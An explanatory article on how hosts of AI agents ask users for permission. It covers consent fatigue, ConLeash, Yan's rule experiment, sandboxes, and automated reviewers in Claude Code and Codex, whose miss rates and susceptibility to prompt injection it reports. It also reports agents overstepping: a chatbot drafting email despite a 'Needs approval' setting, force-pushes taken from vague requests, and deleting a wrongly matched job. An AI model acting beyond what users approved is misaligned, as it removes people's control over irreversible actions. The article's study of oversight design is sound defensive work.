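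Some dangerous calls will fall outside the ten. As the inventory showed, the assistant can leak private data by fetching a web page, which looks like reading. If s is the share of dangerous calls outside the ten, the catch rate becomes 17% × (1 − s). This is higher than the 8% caught by asking about everything as long as s is below about 53%.

Suppose again that one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 250 working days, the assistant would make 50,000 calls, of which 50 would be dangerous.

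| What the assistant asks about | Requests a year | Dangerous calls the operator stops, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 50,000 | 4 |
| Ten serious calls a day, which include every dangerous call | 2,500 | 8 or 9 |
| Ten serious calls a day, with a quarter of dangerous calls outside them | 2,500 | 6 |
| Ten serious calls a day, with 53% of dangerous calls outside them | 2,500 | 4 |

The operator answers 12,500 requests for each dangerous call stopped in the first row and about 300 in the second. Even in the last row, where both designs stop the same number of dangerous calls, one requires the operator to answer 47,500 fewer requests a year.

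The break-even point depends on how much attention falls. If the catch rate after 50 requests were 12% instead of 5%, asking about everything would catch 13.25% of dangerous calls on average, and the shorter list would lose its advantage once 22% of dangerous calls were outside it. If attention did not fall at all, asking about every call would always catch at least as many, and the only reason to ask less would be to save time. The absolute rates matter less, since doubling the operator's catch rates, to 34% early and 10% later, would leave the break-even point at 53%.

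An operator could also require approval for the 40 reversible changes, bringing the total to 50 requests a day. On these assumptions, the catch rate stays at 17%, and the requests cover more of the ways something could go wrong. But this assumes the fiftieth request is as likely to be read properly as the first, which the research on habituation makes doubtful. The extra requests would also mean five times as much attention spent on approvals, mostly for changes the operator could undo.

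The assumption about mornings is probably too generous. Vance and colleagues found that attention recovered only partly overnight, so an operator might start Friday less attentive than on Monday. The office's requests would also be spread over eight hours, which might tire a person less than a concentrated test session, or might interrupt other work so often that the person pays even less attention. Nobody has measured either effect for agents' approval requests.

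An operator who catches 17% of dangerous calls would still approve the other 83%. If that rate applied to forged invoices, an attacker who sent two would have a 97% chance of getting at least one approved. A bookkeeper who knows the suppliers would probably catch more.

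## Asking fewer and clearer questions

An operator can make "ask" rules more effective by removing some questions, which leaves more attention for the rest, and by making those easier to judge.

### Which actions need a question

Phone makers had to decide which permissions justified an interruption long before AI agents existed. In 2012, Android listed 124 permissions in warnings at installation, while Apple's iOS interrupted users about only two. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask For Permission*, argued that a platform should choose a method separately for each permission, since people who keep seeing the same dialog stop reading it. Their procedure works like this:

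1. If the user can easily undo the action, or if abuse would only be annoying, grant the permission automatically and record which app used it.
2. Otherwise, if the user starts the action or can alter it, build the permission into an ordinary control, such as a file picker or a send button.
3. Otherwise, interrupt the user with a dialog.
4. If the action has to work when nobody is there to answer, replace the dialog with a warning at installation.

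When the researchers sorted 83 phone permissions this way, 55% needed no question, 23% could be granted through an ordinary control, 16% needed a dialog and 6% needed an installation warning. Across 20 popular free iPhone apps, they found that a user would see an average of 0.25 dialogs per app. Most interruptions were therefore avoidable, but the researchers did not test whether people would read the rest more carefully.

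Under this procedure, the office assistant could make its 40 reversible changes a day without asking. The host would record each change and offer an undo button. Felt and colleagues suggest something similar for phones, which could show which app last changed the wallpaper and let the user restore the old one. But the first step should not cover reading sensitive files such as the payroll, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

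### Permission through the user's own act

The controls in the second step infer permission from something the user would do anyway. If an app needs a photo, the phone can open a picker and give the app only the pictures the user selects. If an app composes a text message, iOS shows the user an editable preview and sends the message only when the user presses Send. The phone's own software has to draw these controls so that an app cannot disguise them. Roesner and colleagues (2012) built controls of this kind, called access control gadgets. According to Felt and colleagues, that work showed that using the gadgets had the privacy and security effects people expected.

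Suppose the office assistant's operator wants to email the March sales summary to the accountant. If they select the file in a picker, the host can give the assistant access to that file alone, without asking for access to the folder. Once the draft is ready, the host can show the recipient, text and attachment beside a send button. Pressing the button sends the email and gives permission for that message only. If the assistant can control the screen, the host must also prevent it from pressing the button itself.

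Letting users grant access through a picker works only when they know what to select or can see the result before it takes effect. A user who asks which customers complained last month may not know which files contain the answer, so a picker doesn't help and the assistant has to search.

Guessing permission from the wording of a request is less reliable. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its permission was set to "Needs approval". When questioned, it replied that it had inferred permission from the prompt. A draft does little harm, and the user may well have wanted it, but a button drawn by the host would have made clear what the user had approved. The researchers found no way to stop the chatbot from inferring permission except by removing its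 access to the tool.

### What to put in a request

Some actions will still need an interrupting request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of practitioners were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task, and 81.3% were more likely to grant one with clearly limited access. A request that shows only a tool's name lets them judge neither. The office assistant's request to send mail could instead contain these five parts:

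| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Effect | Send one email with one attachment |
| Recipient | An outside address that is not in the firm's address book |
| Data | March sales summary, one spreadsheet |
| Task | You asked: "Email the March sales summary to our accountant" |
| Undo | Not possible after sending |

For a payment, the amount and bank details would replace the attachment. As with a request to enable a tool, the host should fill in every part itself, using the call's arguments and its own records. The host cannot reliably decide whether the action fits the task, but it can show the user's words next to the action so the user can compare them. In the attachment example, the user should check the unfamiliar address.

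Salerno and colleagues want requests to state whether the user can undo an action and how. "Delete 14 files, recoverable for 30 days" is a different request from "Delete 14 files permanently", although the tool may be the same. One of their interviewees described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something else. To prevent this, the host can tie each approval to the exact arguments it displayed, so changing the recipient or attachment requires a new request.

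### When to ask

A host can ask before each action, at checkpoints during a task, or once about a plan. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied checkpoints in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as booking travel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven were dissatisfied with checking only at the end, because an early mistake could ruin everything after it. One participant also disliked checking every step, and would "rather do it myself".

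People typically checked whether the agent's work was right, looked back through the steps to find the error, corrected it, and had the agent redo what followed. Zhou and colleagues built a model that uses the expected time for these stages to determine when the agent should stop for a check. They tested it with 48 people, who each used both the model's checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants preferred them.

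A simplified calculation shows why a middle course can be fastest. Suppose a task has 30 steps of 20 seconds each, and each step has a 3% chance of going wrong. A check takes 15 seconds and finds every error, after which the agent repeats all the steps since the last check. With a check after every k steps, the expected time in seconds is

(30 / k) × (20k + 15) / 0.97ᵏ.

Checking only at the end takes about 26 minutes, checking every step takes 18 minutes, and checking every fifth step takes 13 minutes. But if the chance of an error falls to 0.3% per step, a single check at the end takes 11.2 minutes, and the best set of checkpoints saves only 14 seconds. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of 30% to 60% for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, so checkpoints would probably save less time with more reliable agents.

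The study measured time and mistakes in the work, so it does not show that checkpoints stop agents from exceeding their task. For that purpose, when the checks happen matters more than how many there are. An operator who reviews an agent's work every fifth step can still find that it sent the payroll at step three. The host should therefore always stop for a check before an irreversible action, even if the time model would put the next check later.

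Asking people to approve a plan suits questions about the overall direction of the work, and people reject plans far more often than single commands. For the office assistant's monthly payment run, the operator could combine a plan with a checkpoint. The assistant would prepare all the payments, and the host would show one list of suppliers, amounts and bank details before releasing any money. The operator could remove a line without rejecting the rest. A forged invoice can be easy to miss in a long list, so the host should put any changed bank details at the top.

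### How ConLeash remembers an answer

If the host doesn't save users' answers, it asks the same questions again. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission policy and offered no way to approve actions in advance. Two of the 21 research proposals they reviewed have the opposite fault, because they apply a user's one-time decision to later cases and offer no way to prevent or reverse this.

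The host also has to decide how much each approval covers. Remembering only the tool's name covers too much, as the search of the home directory showed, but remembering the exact command covers too little. Li and colleagues describe command-line agents that save approvals as patterns of command text, so an approval does not carry over to other commands with the same risk. Users then broaden the patterns to be asked less often, and any command that matches runs unchecked.

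ConLeash, the permission system they published in May 2026, remembers the limits of what the user approved. A language model first reduces each tool call to four labels:

- the input scope, such as one file, its folder or the whole local disk;
- the destination, such as the agent's own working text, the local disk or the public internet;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- the effect, such as reading, writing, deleting or running code.

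Conventional software then compares the labels with earlier approvals. If a new call has the labels (i, d, s, E) and an approved boundary has (i′, d′, s′, E′), the call is inside the boundary when

i ⊑ i′, d ⊑ d′, s ⊑ s′ and E ⊆ E′.

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". For example, a file is no broader than its folder, and the folder is no broader than the local disk. All four conditions must hold. Permission to read the sales folder therefore does not cover deleting files there, because the effect is different, or reading a password file there, because the data is sensitive.

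If no approval covers the call, or if the closest rules conflict, ConLeash prompts the user. It offers several scopes, such as one file, its folder or everything below a higher folder, and saves the user's choice as a new rule. Fixed rules and bans that the user writes in ordinary language still override every approval.

In the file-search example, the user has asked the agent to answer a product enquiry and has set a fixed rule against sending files from outside the project folder to external recipients. The agent's calls would go like this:

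| Call | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search the sales folder for prices | No approval yet | ConLeash asks, and the user chooses "this folder", for reading only |
| Search the sales folder again | All four labels inside the boundary | Runs without a question |
| Search the whole home directory | Input scope broader than the folder | ConLeash asks again |
| Compress a sensitive file from the home directory and email it to an outsider | Breaks the fixed rule | Blocked without a question |

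### How well ConLeash works

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences containing 3,538 tool calls. It let through 98.3% of the harmless calls and caught 99.4% of the calls that should have led to a question or a block. It detected every call that crossed an approved boundary but was less dependable with fixed rules. When a sequence broke a fixed rule, ConLeash handled every step correctly in 86.4% of sequences using one server and 73.9% of those using several.

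The researchers had a language model generate these sequences from the tools' descriptions, then reviewed them by hand. They produced the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. The high scores therefore show that the software follows its definition of a boundary consistently, but not that users would want to be asked at the same points.

The test on 50 real agent sessions is a better guide to how often ConLeash would interrupt people. ConLeash detected 278 boundary crossings in 1,435 tool calls, or 19%, so it would have asked about or blocked at least that share. If the office assistant crossed boundaries at the same rate, its 200 daily calls would lead to about 39 interventions, far more than the 10 calls that send something out or cannot be undone. The sessions came from developers, so an office might see fewer interventions, and the number should fall as people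 approve broader scopes. But a boundary crossing is not necessarily dangerous, and asking about every one could bring back consent fatigue.

Speed is another problem. Comparing a call with earlier approvals takes 8.2 milliseconds, but the language model takes 4.69 seconds to label each call. Without saved labels, that would add almost 16 minutes to the office assistant's 200 calls. Labeling errors can also make ConLeash ask unnecessary questions or skip necessary ones. ConLeash cannot yet express some ordinary rules, such as "allow for today" or "never invite people from outside the company".

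Sixteen people each did six recorded tasks, three with ConLeash and three with a conventional choice of "allow", "deny" and "always allow". They chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional design. ConLeash's permanent approvals were safer in one respect, because each had a limited scope. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls run under an earlier approval, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. In three further tasks, participants wrote their own fixed rules, and ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of 48. The failures involved vague wording, such as "don't touch my photos".

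These results don't show how people would behave in daily use. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants reported using "always allow" simply to dismiss questions, yet they rarely chose it in the conventional design while a researcher moderated the session. The main results also describe what participants chose and preferred but not how many out-of-bounds calls they refused, which matters because ConLeash protects users only if they answer its permission questions well.

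### Yan's comparison of three designs

In August 2026, Yan tested how well people answer such questions, and whether writing rules in advance would help. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The day had 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Yan compared three designs:

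- **Approval of everything.** The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A model had decided in advance which actions could run and which needed a question. It let 8 run and sent 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules.** The participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

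Every request described the action in plain words, with the data, recipient or amount, and kept the technical name behind an icon.

| | Approval of everything | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
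| Requests for overreach that people approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved everything, with a 95% interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary work went ahead in all three designs.

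In this test, the automated reviewer flagged every case of overreach, but people still approved almost half of them. Participants who answered 10 requests were no stricter than those who answered 18, approving at least as large a share of the overreach.

### "Ask" as a postponed decision

The participants who wrote rules mostly put off decisions until the agent asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

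Each participant's rules accounted for only about two of the seven requests saved when the number fell from 18 to 10.9. The other five were for harmless actions outside the four categories, which would have run whatever the participant chose, so the total reduction overstates how useful the rules were.

Someone setting a rule for spending or deleting had good reason to choose "ask". Those categories contained both necessary actions and overreach, so "never" would have prevented the participant's airport ride as well as the lounge pass. The "never" rules that participants did set blocked 11 necessary actions. Neither of the two actions involving private information was part of the assigned work, so a "never" rule there would have blocked both without blocking anything necessary. But 23 of 35 participants chose "ask" for private information, and they later approved 32 of the 46 requests. If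 those 23 people had chosen "never", the group would have blocked about 53% of all overreach instead of 40%. They could not have known this when they set the rule, because they had not yet seen what the assistant would do.

It is harder to explain why these participants approved so much more than the others. They may have assumed that writing rules had already dealt with the main risks, but Yan did not ask for their reasons. Selection could explain part of the difference, because the strictest people chose "never" and received no requests, but it cannot explain all of it. Even if everyone who was not asked had refused, the approval rate would have been 54% (133 of 245), still higher than in the other two groups.

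These results are discouraging for the hope that user-written rules would cure consent fatigue. A rule reduces the number of questions only if it settles a decision in advance, and most of these rules postponed the decision to a busier moment. But the experiment did not test fatigue. With 18 requests in about 11 minutes, requiring approval for every request blocked the most overreach. That advantage might disappear with the office assistant's 200 requests, since people in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers refused fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated.

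### Objections to the experiment

Some of the overreach may have been welcome, since a sensible assistant might have suggested some of the 7 actions itself. The approval rates vary accordingly:

| Action | Approval of everything | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
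| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Participants still approved 32%, 40% and 61% of the requests in the three designs when the call confirming their flight was excluded. Few people would object to that call, but it does not account for the gap.

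Participants' earlier answers also suggest that they did not want all of these actions. Before the task, Yan asked them about similar situations. Those in the standing-rules group later received 56 requests for actions to which they had answered "never", and approved 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, so this does not prove that the approvals were mistakes. At the end, Yan asked everyone whether each completed action was "Fine with it" or "Not what I wanted". Those answers would be the best evidence on this point, but the paper does not report them.

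Recruitment is a less serious problem. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later recruited more only for the standing-rules group. Among the 94 participants assigned at random, that group blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than people who approved everything, so the later recruits did not create the difference. However, only 16 of those 94 wrote rules, and the 95% interval runs from 9.8 to 40.2 points.

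The main reason for caution is that the day was simulated. Participants received $10, and the assistant had no access to their money, files or messages. They might have been stricter with their own bank account. They might also have chosen firmer rules after using an assistant for a week, or if the interface had let them limit a rule to certain recipients or amounts. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show that writing the rules caused people to approve more.

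### Rules that settle more

Yan suggests showing people what an "ask" rule will involve before they choose it. The host could display a few typical actions and estimate how often it would ask. If the office assistant's operator saw that an "ask" rule for reading files would mean dozens of requests a day, they might instead choose folders the assistant can read without asking. The host could also let reversible actions start after a short countdown that gives the user time to cancel.

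After repeated approvals, the host could also offer a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated clicks may come from fatigue, so the host should present the rule as a separate decision, state its exact limits, and keep asking about each action until the user confirms the rule.

The office assistant's "send mail" rule could combine these ideas. The operator might let it send meeting confirmations from a fixed template to people in the address book, require a person to press the send button for other messages, and prohibit payroll attachments. If six of the ten serious actions each day were confirmations, four would still need a person's decision. The operator would have to prevent the assistant from editing the address book, because an attacker could otherwise persuade it by email to add their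 address before sending the message.

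## Using sandboxes and automated reviewers in place of questions

Even with good rules and clear requests, a person still has to answer permission questions, and people often approve actions they should refuse. A sandbox removes many of these questions by limiting the damage an action can do. An automated reviewer can answer many of the rest.

### How a sandbox removes questions

Suppose an agent is about to run a script it has just written. Without a sandbox, the script can do anything the user's account can do, so someone has to read it first. If the operating system confines the script to one folder and a few approved servers, the host can run it without a permission prompt.

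Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes such a sandbox for Claude Code. Commands can change files in the current working folder but not outside it. Their internet traffic goes through a proxy, which connects only to approved sites and asks the user about new ones. These limits also apply to any program that a command starts. The sandbox needs both file and network limits, because an agent with open network access could send out private files, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network.

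In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't say how many people or sessions this covers. The reduction also depends on how often a host asked for permission before the sandbox was added, and Claude Code had been asking about most commands.

OpenAI's figures for Codex are similar. Codex starts with network access off and can usually touch only the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval.

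A sandbox could also let the office assistant do more. The firm has no recycle bin, so the operator had to ban the assistant from deleting files. If the sandbox held a copy of the sales folder, the assistant could delete and reorganise files there, and a person could check the result before replacing the originals.

### What a sandbox costs and where it stops

Anthropic calls sandboxes "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is easy to switch on, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, it limits only shell commands. The agent's file tools and MCP servers still run outside it, so the sandbox doesn't restrict what the agent does through a mail server that an operator connects.

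To confine the whole program, the operator can use a separate sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. With the runtime, the operator has to list the project folder, the program's own settings folders, a temporary folder and the network addresses the program needs. The operator should also stop the agent from changing settings that would take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch. If the settings file is missing, the runtime still starts with strict defaults, so a successful start doesn't mean it loaded the operator's rules.

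Tight limits can also lead people to remove them. By default, Codex blocks ordinary network requests and some simple scripts until the user approves them. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits or write far too broad rules. A sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends allowing the specific folders and commands people need, such as one command that runs a project's tests.

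A sandbox offers little protection when an action takes effect on someone else's system. It can stop the office assistant from contacting the mail server, but if the assistant may send mail, the sandbox can't block a payroll file while letting a sales summary through. The same is true of payments, shared calendars and company databases. The agent can also leak anything it can read through any permitted connection. Most of the office assistant's 10 serious calls a day would therefore still need a decision from someone or something else.

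A proxy can extend the boundary a little further. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the user's real GitHub token stays outside the sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential, and a proxy checks that each upload goes to the permitted branch before attaching the real token. An office could build a similar gateway for email, which would hold the mailbox password and accept only messages to people in the address book. But the gateway couldn't check whether the user wanted to send a particular message.

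### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode gives that judgement to a model. It handles tool calls in three tiers:

1. Tools that only read or search run without review, as do calls covered by the user's narrow "allow" rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run, because version control lets the user inspect and reverse them.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

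The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. As a result, it sometimes lacks useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results, the reviewer got worse at spotting overreach. When Anthropic removed the user's messages too, leaving only the tool calls, the reviewer missed less overreach but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

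A separate check scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they appear to contain an attack.

The reviewer works in two stages. A fast check gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags a call, the model looks at the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the fast check alone and for both stages together.

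| | Harmless calls blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Overreach missed, of 52 real actions | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrongful blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the fast check had caught. Anthropic accepted missing more overreach in return for far fewer interruptions. The 17% figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

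After a block, the agent normally keeps working. It receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking a person. If it is running where nobody can answer, it stops.

If these rates held for the office assistant, the reviewer would stop 41 or 42 of the assumed 50 dangerous calls a year and wrongly block about 200 harmless ones. The operator in the earlier estimate stopped at most 8 or 9 dangerous calls. But Anthropic measured its rates on coding work, and a reviewer for office work would have to catch different mistakes.

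### When a vague request looks like consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might tell Claude to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and Claude might then force-push, overwriting the history of the shared code. The request is related to the force-push but does not authorise it. The reviewer can also treat approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

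Anthropic already addresses this problem by instructing the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of the incidents behind these instructions, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic tried to reduce such misses by rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

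This kind of mistake could easily happen in an office. A manager who writes "sort out the overdue invoices" might want a list, a polite email to the supplier or immediate payment, but a reviewer could treat the request as permission to pay. The operator can prevent this by requiring explicit approval of every payment, so that the reviewer never has to infer permission from the request.

### The August figures and the new default

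By August 2026, Anthropic was confident enough in auto mode to make it the default for many users. Its evidence included the experiment with 1,053 testers and the comparison of flagged sessions. In that comparison, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it rated at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a live database is an example. Auto mode did better at every severity level Anthropic tested.

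Those percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm across all sessions. But auto mode sessions may contain more actions, which would give each session more chances to go wrong. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The comparison favours auto mode, but it can't show how much harm the reviewer prevented.

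Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the reviewer. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, which reduced the reviewer's miss rate across all the attacks from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

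Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each.

| Model and host | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own, so this test is weak evidence of how much auto mode helped. In Codex, the reviewer coincided with a fall of about 70% in successful attacks. The designers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

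From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Auto mode at first remained optional for Enterprise customers. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Anthropic says it used the test findings to improve auto mode across its products, but its published figures cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the reviewer handles ordinary correspondence or office documents. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

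### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI released its own reviewer for Codex, called auto-review, in April 2026. OpenAI's documentation describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent keeps the same sandbox and the same rules about when it must ask. The only change is that a second Codex agent answers most of the requests that would otherwise wait for a person.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
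|---|---|---|
| Calls that skip the reviewer | Reading, searching, edits inside the project, and calls covered by narrow "allow" rules | Calls that the sandbox and existing rules already permit |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results |
| Repeated blocks that stop the agent | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
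| What happens then | A person takes over approvals | Codex ends the current turn |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

The miss rates aren't comparable, because OpenAI generated its cases and Anthropic collected real ones. The two companies also disagree about what a reviewer should read. OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's about where an action came from, but it also reads text that the agent or an outsider may have written.

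In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 needed to leave it, and auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A user would therefore see 3 requests instead of the 720 that manual approval would have produced, which is roughly the 200-fold reduction that OpenAI reports.

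Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI took the sample from requests that its own staff had approved, so the figure measures how often the reviewer agrees with their approvals. If staff approved some requests without reading them, a reviewer that correctly refused any of those requests would score lower.

When auto-review blocks an action the user wants, the user can open a list of recent denials and approve that exact action for a single retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which takes the approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

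In testing, Trębacz and colleagues found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. The agent's actions inside the sandbox also never reach the reviewer, so if the sandbox mistakenly includes confidential files or an open connection, auto-review won't correct that.

### Predicting what a user would allow

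A reviewer with a general policy may block something one user does every day and allow something another would refuse. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each user's own answers instead. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person decided whether the assistant could share particular data for 20 requests, such as booking travel or filing taxes. They could choose to share always, share this time, refuse this time or refuse always.

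The system uses a language model that reads the user's past decisions and details such as their age and attitude to privacy. A second program, similar to a film recommender, looks for people who have given similar answers and passes its most confident predictions to the language model.

The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It was right 94.4% of the time when it was most confident, but those cases made up only about 26% of requests. It also predicted that people would share data in 15.2% of the cases where they had refused. This is the worst kind of error for an operator, because it would release data against the user's wishes.

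The system's accuracy is less impressive when compared with a program that always predicts "allow", which would have been right 69.3% of the time because people chose to share in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. The system scored 66.9% with no history for a user and 77.7% with a history of one to four requests.

The test also covered only the answers "always" and "never", which made up less than half of the participants' choices. It left out the cases where participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which are the hardest in which to justify an automatic answer.

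A system that correctly predicts a user's answer could still share data it shouldn't. The researchers sometimes included data that a task did not need, and when participants mistakenly thought it was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A system that learned from those answers would learn to share it too. It is therefore safer to use predictions to refuse to share data or to suggest an answer than to release data without asking.

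### Pincer's digital twin

*Pincer* (Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) decides which files an agent can open based on the user's habits. A separate model, called a digital twin, records the user's requests and the files that earlier tasks used. The agent can see file names but can't open anything without the twin's permission.

Suppose the office manager asks for a summary of the March sales. Pincer would handle it like this:

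1. Before work starts, the twin lists the files it expects the task to need.
2. The agent asks to read a file.
3. The twin votes using the user's requests and the record of past file use. Pincer replaces folder and file names in that record and in the agent's request with random codes, so that a misleading name can't influence the vote.
4. The twin votes again after also reading the file's contents and the agent's reason for wanting it.
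5. It votes a third time after comparing the request with the list from step 1.
6. If all three votes are in favour, the operating system opens the file to the agent. Pincer removes the access when the task ends.

The researchers give a short proof of what this design guarantees. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the three votes, Pincer grants access only when

v₁ ∧ v₂ ∧ v₃ = grant,

where ∧ means "and". A grant therefore requires v₁, the vote that never sees the file's contents or the agent's explanation. Nothing written in either can turn a refusal in that vote into a grant. But the proof doesn't show that the vote is correct, since a model casts it and can misjudge what the task needs.

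Rathee and colleagues tested the design on invented histories for a software developer and a lawyer. They compared it with several alternatives, including the three in this table.

| Who decides | Developer: forbidden requests granted | Developer: needed requests granted | Lawyer: forbidden requests granted | Lawyer: needed requests granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model without the user's history | 48.9% | 98.1% | 30.9% | 93.7% |
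| A model with the history but no protection from planted text | 61.9% | 98.1% | 32.6% | 96.2% |
| A list of permitted files fixed at the start | 63.5% | 91.3% | 16.0% | 98.1% |
| Pincer | 28.4% | 89.7% | 8.1% | 90.9% |

The unprotected model with access to the user's history granted more forbidden requests than the model with no history, so Pincer's advantage probably comes from how it separates trusted information from the rest.

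Pincer also refused more requests that the agent needed. For the lawyer, it granted half as many forbidden requests as the fixed list but refused 9.1% of the needed ones, compared with 1.9% for the list. The twin can pass a request to the user after refusing it repeatedly, so the user would still have to answer some questions.

The results come from two invented people, each tested with a different model, so they don't show whether Pincer suits lawyers better than developers. The alternatives used two to five times as many tokens as an agent with no protection, and Pincer used two to three times as many as the alternatives. Rathee and colleagues expect to reduce Pincer's token use, partly by letting the agent request several files at once. So far they have built Pincer only for files, so it would not control whether the office assistant can send an email.

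### Constant questions or opaque review

Michael and Roesner argue that current products make users choose between too many questions and too little control. They examined Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and two modes of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer, had no permission settings for that browser. The agent mode opened Gmail without asking, although the chat mode needed permission to do so.

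Their most serious example is the email draft that the Claude chatbot created without asking under its "Needs approval" setting. A browser log recorded that the action required no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users would expect from the setting's name that a person would decide, but a model sometimes decided instead. Someone who chose "Needs approval" because they distrusted automatic review could not have known it was happening.

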